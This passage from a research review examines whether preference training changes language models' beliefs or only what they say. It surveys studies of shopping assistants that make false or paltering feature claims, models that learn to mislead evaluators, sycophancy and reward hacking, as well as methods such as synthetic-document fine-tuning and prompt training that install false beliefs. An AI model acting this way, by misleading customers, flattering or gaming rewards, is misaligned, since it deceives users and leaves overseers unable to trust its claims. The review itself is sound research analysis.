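Some of the replies also suggest that the model's beliefs have not changed. In one example, a customer insisted on a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, and the table didn't specify the cheapest one's filter. The trained assistant recommended the cheapest one as an option that "may meet your requirement" and left out that a slightly more expensive one definitely had the filter. If the assistant had believed the cheapest one had the filter, it would not have needed to write "may". Liang and colleagues call this paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements, and they found much more of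 it after training. But the microwave reply contains no such hedge, and training can reward cautious wording whatever the model believes.

### What the index can miss

The results are therefore good evidence that the trained assistants often say things they don't believe, but much weaker evidence that training left their beliefs unchanged.

The index is based on a correlation, which doesn't change when every belief shifts by the same amount. If training raised all the model's beliefs by 0.2, $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ and $\sigma_p$ would stay the same, and so would the index for any given set of claims. A general expectation that products have whatever customers ask for would shift beliefs in roughly this way. Plotting how often the model makes a claim at each level of belief wouldn't reveal such a shift either, because the plot would look the same however many products had moved from one level to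 another.

The index can also rise even when claims still depend entirely on belief. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims a feature whenever its belief is above 0.5. The index is then 0.13. If training lowers the threshold to 0.1, the index rises to 0.48, a larger increase than the one in the marketplace. The model has become less scrupulous, but it isn't indifferent to truth, because it still never claims a feature when its belief is below 0.1.

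Cramér's V has a different weakness in that it reveals very little about unspecified features. If training had made Llama-3-8b treat every unspecified feature as present and had changed nothing else, V would have fallen only from 0.575 to about 0.54, based on the percentages for the untrained model. Most of the actual fall must therefore come from features that the table lists as absent. A change of belief is least likely there, so Liang and colleagues are probably right about those cases.

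Yet according to the illustrative model of rewarded speakers, belief could have changed most for the unspecified features. The marketplace claims alone can't show whether it did. For Llama-3-8b, the odds of a false claim rose about 21-fold for unspecified features and 16-fold for absent ones. The illustrative model multiplies the odds of a rewarded claim by the same factor whether or not belief changes, so these fairly similar increases are compatible with belief having changed or stayed the same.

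The belief question was also poorly suited to unspecified features, because it allowed only "yes" or "no" when the correct answer is that the table doesn't settle it. A model that treats a missing entry as a sign of absence will answer differently from one that assigns presence and absence equal probability, though neither has misread the table. The question used to classify the assistant's claims did include an "uncertain" option. Liang and colleagues pooled the original test scenarios to compute the index, and they acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture what a model is uncertain about. Average beliefs for each kind of entry, before and after training, would be more informative than the index.

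A model's later answers may also fail to show what it believed earlier. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) criticises a study that compared a model's answer to a reasoning problem with its later answer to a simpler question, because the later answer shows what the model favours when it faces the easier question, not what it believed when it gave the first one. Similarly, a shopping assistant might rely on a hopeful assumption during a sales conversation, but check the table when it is later asked a plain yes-or-no question. Comparing the two answers would then suggest that the assistant had lied, when it had only been careless.

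Tests outside the shopping task don't settle whether preference training changed the model's beliefs. In the earlier paper by Liang and colleagues, the training barely changed Llama-3-8b's average score on a general benchmark for made-up answers, from 0.44 to 0.43. It also lowered accuracy on a test of common misconceptions. The training evidently didn't destroy the model's general knowledge, but neither test covers what features a phone is likely to have when its table is incomplete.

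### Models trained by biased judges

*Tall Tales at Different Scales* (Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues, 2023) was an earlier attempt to check whether models believe what a flawed judge rewards. The models read a short passage and answered a question about it. The judge was a Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on correct labels for ordinary questions and reversed labels for questions about fruit. Some models were trained to imitate answers that the judge accepted, and others were trained by reinforcement learning with the judge's confidence as the reward. Both kinds learned to give false answers about fruit.

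To test whether the models believed these answers, Hofstätter and colleagues changed the passage. A model that changes its answer to keep contradicting the passage must be using the correct information, so they count it as lying. If its answer stays the same whatever the passage contains, the test can't identify a belief.

They found many examples of the first pattern, in models with as few as 1.3 billion parameters, but did not count them systematically. One of their examples is also muddled. The passage stated that apples are high in potassium, and the question was whether they are low in it. A model based on GPT-3.5 answered "No", which agrees with the passage, but then added that apples are not a good source of potassium, which contradicts it.

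The same model said that bananas are green whether the passage called them yellow or green, so Hofstätter and colleagues gave it two practical choices. It suggested that a girl whose favourite colour is yellow might like to paint an apple instead of a banana, yet it chose the banana to add some yellow to a still life. The researchers treat the second answer as a sign that the model was lying about the colour. But the first answer fits a real belief that bananas aren't yellow, and the two together suggest that the model may not have had one stable belief about their colour.

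The researchers also asked "Are you sure?" After training only on fruit questions, the GPT-3.5 model tended to maintain its false answers and retract its true ones, on every subject. Maintaining a claim under challenge is usually a sign of belief, but a general habit of contradicting the truth would produce the same pattern here. Another result suggests that truthful answers remained easy to elicit. Llama-2-7B, trained on the same fruit questions, answered truthfully 15% of the time, and adding two correct examples to the prompt, neither about fruit, raised this to 48%.

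Training a model to contradict a passage may tend to preserve its knowledge, because the model has to read the passage correctly to earn the reward. By contrast, a customer who wants to hear that a phone has 5G rewards that answer every time, so an assistant can give it without using the table.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied training closer to the ordinary kind. They found that models trained with an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators that wrong answers were correct, in both question answering and programming. When they instead trained models with a reward for actual correctness, correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. In the question-answering task, this was largely because the explanations were unconvincing.

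Approval can reward convincing mistakes. But correctness and approval scores don't show what the model believed, because a model that knew its answers were wrong could get the same scores as one that believed them.

### Truth in the activations

Researchers can compare how a model represents truth before and after training, instead of asking it questions. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, using base versions of Llama and Mistral, which have learned only to predict text, and later versions trained as assistants. They used simple statements about facts such as which country a city is in. For each model, they calculated a "truth direction", which is the difference between the average activations for true statements and for false ones.

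The direction found in the base model also worked in the finished models. When Du and colleagues used it to separate true statements from false ones in the finished Llama model, its accuracy was within four percentage points of that of the finished model's own direction on all six sets of statements. On statements about cities, the base model's direction was slightly more accurate (95.9% against 94.7%). Adding it to the finished model's activations switched the model's verdicts between "true" and "false" about as effectively as adding the finished model's own direction.

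To find where the models store facts, they ran a model on a false statement, replaced some of its activations with activations from a true statement, and recorded which replacements changed the model's verdict. The locations that mattered were nearly the same before and after training. Copying activations from the base model into a trained one almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Training had apparently kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

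The direction can stay the same while the model's beliefs change, just as a thermometer can keep working while the temperature changes. The probes did show that the trained models still represented these particular facts correctly, but the facts were uncontroversial, such as which country a city is in, and nobody has a reason to reward a model for getting them wrong. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because Meta's finished Llama had gone through every stage of training, while the intermediate version came from a separate project with its own data.

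Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, ran a harder test. They fitted a probe, trained the model in a way that rewarded false statements, and then applied the same probe again. The three-billion-parameter model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. It received a reward $b$ for saying that the conclusion followed, even without a proof. It received a reward $r$ for saying that the conclusion did not follow, but only if it also correctly listed everything that did.

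Before this training, the model got such lists right 77% of the time, so an honest "no" was worth $0.77r$ on average. Training should favour bluffing whenever $0.77r$ is less than $b$. In runs where $0.77r$ was well below $b$, the model came to say that nearly every conclusion followed, but the probe could still read the correct answer from the model's activations.

This evidence is stronger because it comes from the old probe rather than one refitted after training. A refitted probe can succeed by finding any remaining trace of the answer, even if the model no longer represents truth as it did before. Bottman and Oblomkov cite another study in which refitted probes stayed as accurate after this kind of training, but the direction they had to use rotated.

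This is a clear example of an assertion shift. But the reward came from a program, not from people's preferences. The correct answer also followed from the text the model was given, much like a feature that the table lists as absent, so training was unlikely to change the model's belief. No comparable study has used a frozen probe to test claims with weak evidence when the reward comes from human approval.

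In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) tracked how language models judged the truth of political claims at each stage of training, including DPO. They presented the claims as social-media posts and varied the poster's job. The base version of OLMo-2 32B, an open model, was slightly more likely to judge a claim true if the poster had a lower-status job, such as line cook. After training, it was slightly less likely to do so. The reversal appeared when the model was trained on example answers, before DPO.

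AlDahoul and Zaki also found a direction in the activations that represented the poster's status, and measured how strongly it pushed the verdict towards "false". On a scale where 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points, the push was 0.005 after training on the example answers, 0.009 after DPO and 0.011 in the final model. The gap in the model's answers had already reached its full size before DPO. Preference training thus seems to have strengthened the influence of the poster's status on the model's judgement without much changing what the model said.

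That is the opposite of an assertion shift, but the effect is tiny. It appeared with only one training recipe, and none of seven commercial models doubted lower-status posters more. The effect also concerns whom a model trusts, and nobody had rewarded the model for doubting such posters. Over their full training, all six model families became better at telling true claims from false ones.

### Giving way to the user

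A model may agree with a user without changing what it believes, so sycophancy provides another way to compare stages of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of five model families on multiple-choice questions. They separated how firmly a model held its answer from how far a user's suggestion moved it.

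Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 90% and the user's wrong answer 5%. The correct answer leads by $\ln(0.90/0.05)$, or 2.89. If the user's suggestion changes the probabilities to 60% and 35%, the lead falls by 2.35 to 0.54, although the model's answer is still correct. Counting only changed answers would miss this shift and make a confident model look harder to influence than it is.

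Yao and colleagues found that base models already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and gave more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable source's, so preference training can't be the origin of this tendency. However, base models largely kept their answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every later version abandoned its answers more often than its base did. This included versions further trained only on example answers, so preference training is not the only cause of backing down.

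When the user also named another answer, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. Under Bayes' rule, the same objection should overturn a weak belief much more easily than a strong one. Yao and colleagues therefore interpret giving up the answer as compliance rather than a response to evidence, which would make it another case where a model changes what it says but not what it believes.

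Their measure of firmness comes from the model's answer probabilities, but trained models are often more confident than their accuracy justifies, so some answers that looked firm may have rested on weak beliefs. Asking the same question again in a new conversation would help show whether the model's answer had changed only within the original one.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities. The researchers trained each version on documents implying either that graders reward finished tasks or that they reward honesty. The late version seemed more likely to break a promise to be honest when it had learned that graders reward finished tasks. A sincere mistake shouldn't depend on what graders reward, so the result suggests dishonesty that varies with the expected reward. The evidence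 is tentative, and the training run did not use human preferences.

### Why value is not belief

Preference training can change a model's internal state in ways that resemble a change of belief. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a model's internal estimate of how well it will do at its current task. They wrote conversations in which a model has to rewrite paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. They averaged the difference between Qwen3-8B's activations just before and just after a paragraph satisfied the rule, and called the resulting direction the value axis.

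Next, Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to prefer one word, such as "grapefruit", when choosing from short lists. Before training, the preferred word scored highest on the value axis in 21% of trials, which is close to chance. After training, it did so in 36.2%. The change carried over to ordinary sentences containing the word, and it also affected programming. When they told a model to use its preferred word in variable names, it wrote fewer comments explaining its code, as it also did when they increased the value signal directly.

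DPO therefore changed more than the choice of words. But Jiang and colleagues define value as the expected chance of success, and a false statement can have a high chance of success. A dishonest seller may be very confident that saying "yes, it has 5G" will please the customer while knowing that the phone doesn't have it. A single word such as "grapefruit" can't be true or false at all. They also found that the preferred word's value didn't rise when the word appeared in the user's message, which suggests that the axis measures the assistant's confidence in its own course of action.

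The result matters for measuring belief because a change in the value signal is easy to mistake for a change in belief. Increasing the signal made the model more likely to say that its solution to a mathematics problem would be correct, and less likely to reconsider. If customers reward claims about 5G, an assistant might make them more confidently and be less likely to withdraw them, even if its estimate of whether phones have 5G has not changed. Questions such as "are you sure?" could then falsely suggest that its belief had changed.

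### What an adequate study would measure

A better study would compare the same model immediately before and after preference training, and would add a second copy trained with raters who knew whether the product had the feature. Liang and colleagues have trained models in this second way, by letting a simulated customer learn how the purchase turned out before rating the conversation. When people tried both assistants, 64% of those who bought through the assistant trained on uninformed ratings regretted their purchase, compared with 23% for the other. If training strengthened the belief that products had unspecified features only in the assistant with uninformed raters, their ratings would be the likely cause.

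The analysis should keep three possible changes apart. Let $\ell$ be the log-odds of the model's belief that a feature is present. A simple description of its claims is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{claim})}{1-P(\text{claim})} = \alpha + \lambda\,\ell$$

An assertion shift raises $\alpha$, so the model makes more claims at the same level of belief. Indifference to truth moves $\lambda$ towards zero. A belief shift raises $\ell$. When Llama-3-8b's positive claims about unspecified features rose from 20.9% to 84.5%, the left side of the equation rose by 3.0. With $\lambda$ at 1, this increase could come entirely from a rise of 3.0 in $\alpha$ with no change in belief, or from a rise in belief from 0.20 to 0.84 with no change in $\alpha$. Researchers would need a separate measure of belief to tell these explanations apart, and they would have to report it for each of the present, absent and unspecified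 features.

Bets would avoid the problem of a model that has learned to say yes. Suppose a 5G plan earns the warehouse 10 if the phone supports 5G and nothing otherwise. A model that maximizes expected profit should buy the plan at a price of 4 only if it gives the phone more than a 0.4 probability of supporting 5G, so varying the price shows roughly what probability it assigns. Some of the bets should pay out when the phone lacks 5G, in case training has only made the model more likely to buy.

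Researchers could compare these estimates with a probe fitted before preference training and then left unchanged. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that such probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than to whether the model believes it. This is a serious problem here because preference training is designed to make the rewarded claims more likely. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) suggests a partial check. It measures how strongly the model favours each of a fixed set of summaries at every stage of training. Researchers could do the same with statements about products to see how much more likely each had become, and whether the probe's scores had risen by more than that increase could explain.

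If the study found no change in belief, it would also need to show that it could have detected one. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training that could provide the comparison. The training directly rewards a model for treating a false fact in its prompt as true, provided that the model doesn't cite the prompt as its reason. If bets and probes didn't detect a shift in such a model, they would be of little use for measuring belief in the shop.

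Finally, the study should repeat the whole training several times. Bottman and Oblomkov found that near the threshold between honesty and bluffing, runs that differed only in their random seed could end differently. A single pair of models might therefore show a shift, or no shift, by chance.

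## Experiments that install beliefs by training on text

In most experiments that set out to change a model's beliefs, researchers write text that takes a false claim for granted and train the model to predict it, much as developers train a new model on books and web pages. These experiments don't use preference training, in which raters may reward a model for pleasing them, so they can't show that customers' ratings change beliefs. They do show that further training can change what a model treats as true, and they give some idea of when it does.

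The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning. To make a model believe that cakes bake at 450°F, researchers have another model write thousands of textbook passages, news articles and other documents set in a world where that is the standard temperature, then train the first model on them. Developers also use the method in practice. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on synthetic documents that fit the company's written principles for the model, and also uses example answers and reinforcement learning.

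### Three ways to install a false fact

Slocum and colleagues compared synthetic documents with two other methods. They installed 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The first method was prompting. Claude wrote 20 system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation) to convince the model of the false fact, and the researchers used the one that worked best. The second method, AlphaEdit, edits the model's weights directly. It changes the link between a subject and an attribute, so that "the best temperature for baking cakes" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F.

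To make the synthetic documents, the researchers started with several paragraphs about a world in which the false fact is true, including supporting evidence and consequences. A model then proposed types of document, wrote the documents and revised them. They trained on 40,000 of these documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these pages, the trained model tended to bring up the false fact in unrelated conversations.

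The facts came in four grades of plausibility:

| Kind of false fact | Example | What the model already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Event after its training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Event before its training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
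| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Enough to find the error on inspection |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | A great deal of text that says otherwise |

### Whether the model uses and defends the claim

The researchers first tested whether the model applied each false fact in other tasks. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the truth, and the researchers left out unclear answers. Prompting and synthetic documents did well, except on some claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Direct editing mostly failed, and often installed only part of the story.

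Prompting and synthetic documents gave different results under pressure. In one test, the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. Belief in the false fact fell only slightly in the document-trained models but a lot in the prompted ones. In another test, they asked the model to find the errors in a passage that contained the false fact. Document-trained models usually missed them, except for the least plausible facts. In debates, some of these models cited details from the invented world to try to convince their opponent.

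Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers had a document-trained version of Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, write up to 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning before answering. It changed sides while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one case it noted that 350°F was common advice and still settled on 450°F. Slocum and colleagues point out that this may reflect how developers train models to reason more than the strength of the belief, because that training gives models little practice in questioning their own knowledge.

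A model might pass some of these tests by pretending to believe the false fact. To check, the researchers told a model that had not been trained on the documents to pretend that the fact was true. It answered direct questions as a believer would, but did poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The document-trained models mostly kept their answers under the same instruction, so they probably were not pretending.

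Claims that contradict basic knowledge gave mixed results. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. By the operational definition used here, the model at most partly believed the law.

### Whether the claim looks true inside the model

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on general knowledge and applied it to the installed facts. After either prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the false fact as true and the real one as false. But the prompted models had often abandoned the same false facts under pressure, so an ordinary probe evidently can't distinguish a lasting belief from an assumption adopted for one conversation.

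They therefore designed a harder test, called adversarial probing. They installed 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model, and also included 20 uninstalled facts in the test. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. Because its training examples included installed falsehoods, the probe could use any feature that distinguished them from the true facts. The installed true facts prevented it from succeeding just by detecting which subjects the synthetic documents had covered.

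Slocum and colleagues found that even this probe could not distinguish the most plausible false facts from real knowledge. It failed to detect any of the false events dated after the training data ended, and three of the five dated before. It did classify the subtle errors and the claims that contradict basic knowledge as false.

Events after the cutoff are weak evidence that training can overturn a belief, since the model had no contrary belief and already found many of them plausible. Events before the cutoff are a better test, because the model's training data included reports of what really happened. The probe may also underestimate belief in the less plausible facts. It seemed to rely partly on how normal a statement was, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, but a model can represent a fact as unusual and still believe it.

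Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to a false fact before training, measured with multiple-choice questions, was a good predictor of whether training would install it. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most of their tests, which fits the prediction that weakly evidenced claims shift most easily. The model's ratings of a fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 were a much weaker predictor.

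### What kind of text changes a belief

Variety in the training documents matters more than repetition. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the same description, the model still gave the false answer to direct questions but applied it much less in other tasks. Preference training in a shop might have the same limitation if it rewards only one kind of sentence. The assistant could learn to say that phones have 5G without using that claim when it bundles mobile plans.

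The apparent reliability of the text made little difference. The model believed the claims about as strongly whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. The researchers also put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked, the model easily recognised from the notice that the documents were untrustworthy, but training on them still installed the belief, except for claims that contradicted basic knowledge.

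An instruction to pretend had a much larger effect. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which a system prompt listed the false facts, labelled them as false and instructed the model to act as if they were true. Once the prompt was removed, the model no longer showed the belief. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Inoculation prompting works in a similar way.

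They also trained models on conversations without any such instruction, which is closer to preference training. Conversations worked as well as documents when the model learned to predict both the user's messages and the assistant's replies. Training only on the replies, as developers usually do, produced weaker beliefs. Preference training also adjusts only the model's replies, so it may install beliefs less effectively than training on documents did.

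### Belief in any fact the prompt supplies

Installing beliefs with synthetic documents requires a new training run for each set of beliefs. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe whatever fact appeared between two tags in its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts and had other models write documents about them. They trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, to predict each document with the matching fact placed before it.

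They tested the model on facts that had not appeared in training. Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tags or the prompt in either the answer or the model's written reasoning. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Beyond 100, each tenfold increase in the number of training facts added about 0.1.

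Part of this rise came from the model no longer saying where it got the fact. In a smaller experiment, the original model acted on the false fact in 30% of answers, and did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. After training on 40 facts with 500 documents each, these figures rose to 57% and 32%. A larger, 27-billion-parameter Qwen model acted on the facts about 90% of the time after the full training, but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that this larger model was mostly following the tags.

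They then added the reinforcement learning stage, which gives a response a reward of 1 if it treats the fact as true without citing the prompt, even in its reasoning. This raised the belief rate further, and on some tests the rate matched that of models trained on documents about a single fact.

Sutradhar and Roger trust the belief rate less after this stage because the reward is almost the same as the measure. Before this stage, a model that used a fact without mentioning the prompt gave some sign of treating the fact as its own knowledge. Afterwards, training had rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, so a model that had learned only to do that would score just as well. The researchers ran the main tests on different kinds of question from those used in training, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Some early attempts show that the measure can be very misleading.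 At one setting, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely and still reached a belief rate of 1.0.

They also tried adding a penalty for moving away from the original model, as RLHF does. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the model did not learn to act on the facts. According to the formula for the optimum of training, such a small penalty should hardly matter, because a reward of 1 would multiply a response's weight by $e^{100}$. Real training can evidently stop far short of that optimum. But the penalty blocked the behaviour as well as any belief behind it, so this result doesn't show that RLHF leaves beliefs unchanged when it changes what a model says.

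### The internal readout of falsity

Sutradhar and Roger wanted evidence that was not directly shaped by the reward, so they examined the activations with a tool called a Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation in the middle of the network makes the model more likely to produce. They counted how many of the top ten words, in English or Chinese, expressed falsity, such as "wrong" or "mistaken".

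Just after reading a false fact, the original model averaged 0.53 such words, compared with 0.007 after a true one. After document training on tagged facts, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010. The model that had also gone through reinforcement learning showed no meaningful difference between true and false facts. To check that training had not made the original lens unreliable, the researchers fitted a new lens to each trained model, and the results did not change.

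The readout therefore gives no sign that the trained models privately regarded the facts as false, but it does not show that they believed them. A model that followed the tags without considering whether the facts were true would produce the same result. Training also seems to have made the models less alert to falsehood in general. When false statements appeared in the prompt without tags, the average number of falsity words fell from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3 in the trained ones.

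Challenging the models gave some support for the lens. The original model maintained a false fact after two rebuttals in 0.6% of conversations, the document-trained model in 47%, and the model with added reinforcement learning in 55%. This last model was less likely to maintain facts with more falsity words (correlation −0.37). The document-trained model showed no such relationship, so the lens may not measure the same thing at every stage of training.

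Sutradhar and Roger also found that training a model on documents about one false fact can make it more likely to accept other false claims. They asked models whether invented entities, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The original model gave an average probability of 0.8% that they were. Models trained on a single false fact gave 34%, although they remained confident about things that do exist. The version with tagged facts gave 12%.

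### A belief that later training ignored

A model can also pass the behavioural tests of belief and then learn from new training as if the belief weren't there. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, or earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in a task. Learning to reward hack can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations, as training on insecure code can, and an inoculation prompt can prevent this. They asked whether first installing the belief that hacking is acceptable would also prevent it.

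Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to help developers find flaws. The model then expressed this view when questioned, applied it in related tasks, defended it in debate and judged its own hacking more favourably. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming problems where it could cheat. It became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs with the documents, and from 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without them.

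Another set of documents did shape later learning. These documents said that models that hack judge ethical questions by their consequences, a connection the original model did not make. When a model trained on them learned to hack, it began to reason about ethics that way. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. They suspect that the first set even strengthened the existing link between hacking and misbehaviour.

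The belief that hacking is acceptable is a value judgement, and they tested only one model, so the result may not extend to factual beliefs about ovens or phones. It is still a reason to be cautious about the tests. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* describes language models as having a collection of belief-like tendencies and few crisp beliefs that researchers can easily check. Training could change the tendencies that the tests cover and leave others as they were. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that an installed belief is no easier to verify than any other. Researchers still have to rule out role-play and check that the model holds the belief in different contexts.

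### Beliefs about oneself

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Yuqi Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own side of a conversation, which is closer to how a shopping assistant is trained. The replies were short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of about 340 replies expressed one belief: that the speaker was worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The replies almost never named the belief.

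The design comes from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory of depression. Beck held that a belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate thoughts as well as their rules for living, how they cope, what they notice and remember, and how they explain events. If the training had taught the models only a way of talking, their responses in these other areas should not have moved towards the same belief.

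Wu and colleagues tested this with 96 situations, each followed by six possible replies, one for each belief. They recorded the reply to which the model assigned the highest probability. In ten models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, training on immediate thoughts raised the share of choices that matched the trained belief from 17% to between 31% and 41% on the other kinds of question.

Training on emotionally neutral replies did not have this effect. Among the models' choices that matched the positive or negative tone of the training, 46% to 52% expressed the trained belief. A general shift in tone would have produced about 33%, so it cannot alone explain the result.

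The training also affected answers to factual questions. The researchers added "I don't know" as an option to a multiple-choice test and looked at questions that both the "incapable" and the "capable" models answered correctly without it. The "incapable" models gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the "capable" models did. Without the option, the two kinds of model got about the same number of questions right, so the "incapable" models still had the knowledge but were less likely to state it. On factual questions, this is an assertion shift, though the models withheld true answers instead of giving false ones as a flatterer would.

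### Belief or character

Training changed more than the model's assertions, and the other change could be in a belief about itself or in a character it plays. The strongest evidence for a belief is that the effect lasted when Wu and colleagues changed the model's role. The model was trained with an instruction saying that it was an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When they removed this instruction or replaced it with a standard one for an assistant, between 44% and 88% of the shift remained.

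Other results fit better with the models having learned to play a character. Describing the personality in a prompt, without any training, reproduced the effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. The trained models also expressed the belief largely regardless of the situation. When the researchers subtracted how much training had raised the likelihood of each reply to the neutral request "Say something", the shift in one model fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief over others with the same tone. Much of the effect was therefore a general tendency to sound incapable.

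We would expect a person who believes they are incapable to apply that belief more in some situations than others, and to reconsider it if they kept succeeding. Wu and colleagues did not test how the models respond to contrary evidence. They use "belief" for a pattern of responses that behaves as the theory predicts, and the models' responses meet that definition. The results show a persistent character, but it may or may not involve a belief under the stricter definition used here, which includes holding a claim when challenged.

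A false belief is especially hard to tell from a role when the claim is about the model itself, because a model that acts incapable helps make it true that it is incapable. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, report a similar case from preliminary experiments. Documents that discussed Claude's tendency to hack rewards, without showing any examples, could increase or decrease how often a model did so. A false belief about whether a phone has 5G is easier to tell from a role, because what the assistant says doesn't change the phone.

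Political views fall between the two. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes training models on liberal or conservative conversations. The effect of this training was weaker on questions less related to it, but still appeared on a test of gender bias.

### False reasoning with few wider effects

The effects of training on falsehoods do not always spread in this way. In an experiment from July 2026, researchers asked Qwen 2.5 32B to infer from each of 400 blog posts whether the author was male or female. The model had to give reasons and commit to an answer, and it was wrong 29% of the time. The researchers trained one copy of the model on its wrong answers and the reasoning behind them, and another on its right answers and reasoning. In a second comparison, they trained two copies on only the correct cases, but reversed the final answers for one of them.

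They then looked for dishonesty elsewhere, using questions on topics that the Chinese government censors, questions with false premises, and tests of sycophancy and of lying under pressure. Training on true answers and training on false answers had nearly the same effects. On the censorship questions, for example, both sets of trained models adopted the government's framing about 14 percentage points less often than the original model. The pattern was similar with DPO, although the researchers built the pairs of answers themselves instead of asking people which they preferred.

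They also tried training on answers that the model probably knew to be wrong. They picked 34 false answers that another model had rated as persuasive, and a probe could recover the correct answer from the activations 74% of the time. This training made the model adopt the government's framing slightly more often, but it did not affect the model's results on the test of lying under pressure.

The experiment measured whether dishonesty spread, not whether the model came to believe its wrong answers, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that training can install beliefs. Unlike the false statements in the other experiments, its wrong answers also have no shared belief behind them. A wrong guess about one blogger implies nothing about the next, so no single false belief would make all the wrong answers more likely. By contrast, every cake document assumes the same oven temperature, and every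 "incapable" reply expresses the same view of the speaker. Wu and colleagues found that replacing some of the replies with ones expressing a different belief weakened the effect more than replacing them with neutral ones. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that documents installed a belief more reliably when they agreed with one another.

The claims that customers reward are all ones they hoped to hear, so training on them could still produce either general optimism about products or a habit of flattery. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, an instruction to pretend kept false statements from becoming beliefs, and customer ratings also lack that instruction.

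## Motivated reasoning in language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that writes arguments for a convenient answer might persuade itself, as the human debaters did. But its reasoning could also be a rationalization of an answer it had already reached for other reasons.

Suppose the table doesn't specify whether a phone has 5G. The shopping assistant reasons that most recent phones have it and tells the customer that this one does. Even if it would have said yes regardless of the reasons it found, it may still believe the claim, because people also give after-the-fact reasons for things they sincerely believe. That leaves three possibilities, which predict different results:

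| What happens | Is the answer settled before the reasoning? | Does removing the reasoning change the answer? | Does the model rely on 5G in the warehouse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model rationalizes a claim it doesn't believe | Yes | No | No |
| The model rationalizes a claim it already believes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model persuades itself | No | Yes | Yes, at least while the reasoning is in its prompt |

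Most research on model reasoning examines when the answer forms and whether it depends on the reasoning. Such research can distinguish rationalization from self-persuasion, but finding out whether a rationalizing model believes its answer requires a test like the warehouse task.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, distinguish faithful reasoning, which accurately records how the model reached its answer, from motivated reasoning, which is biased towards a conclusion the model wanted to reach. Reasoning can be both, since a model could sincerely accept its own biased reasoning and record it accurately.

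### Reasoning against instructions

Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B to favour one kind of choice, then told it to follow principles that favoured the opposite. They did this in five settings:

| Choice rewarded in training | Principles given in the test |
|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | Avoid harm |
| Take the safe option | Take risks |
| Take the risky option | Play safe |
| Take a smaller reward now | Wait for a larger one |
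| Wait for a larger reward | Take a smaller one now |

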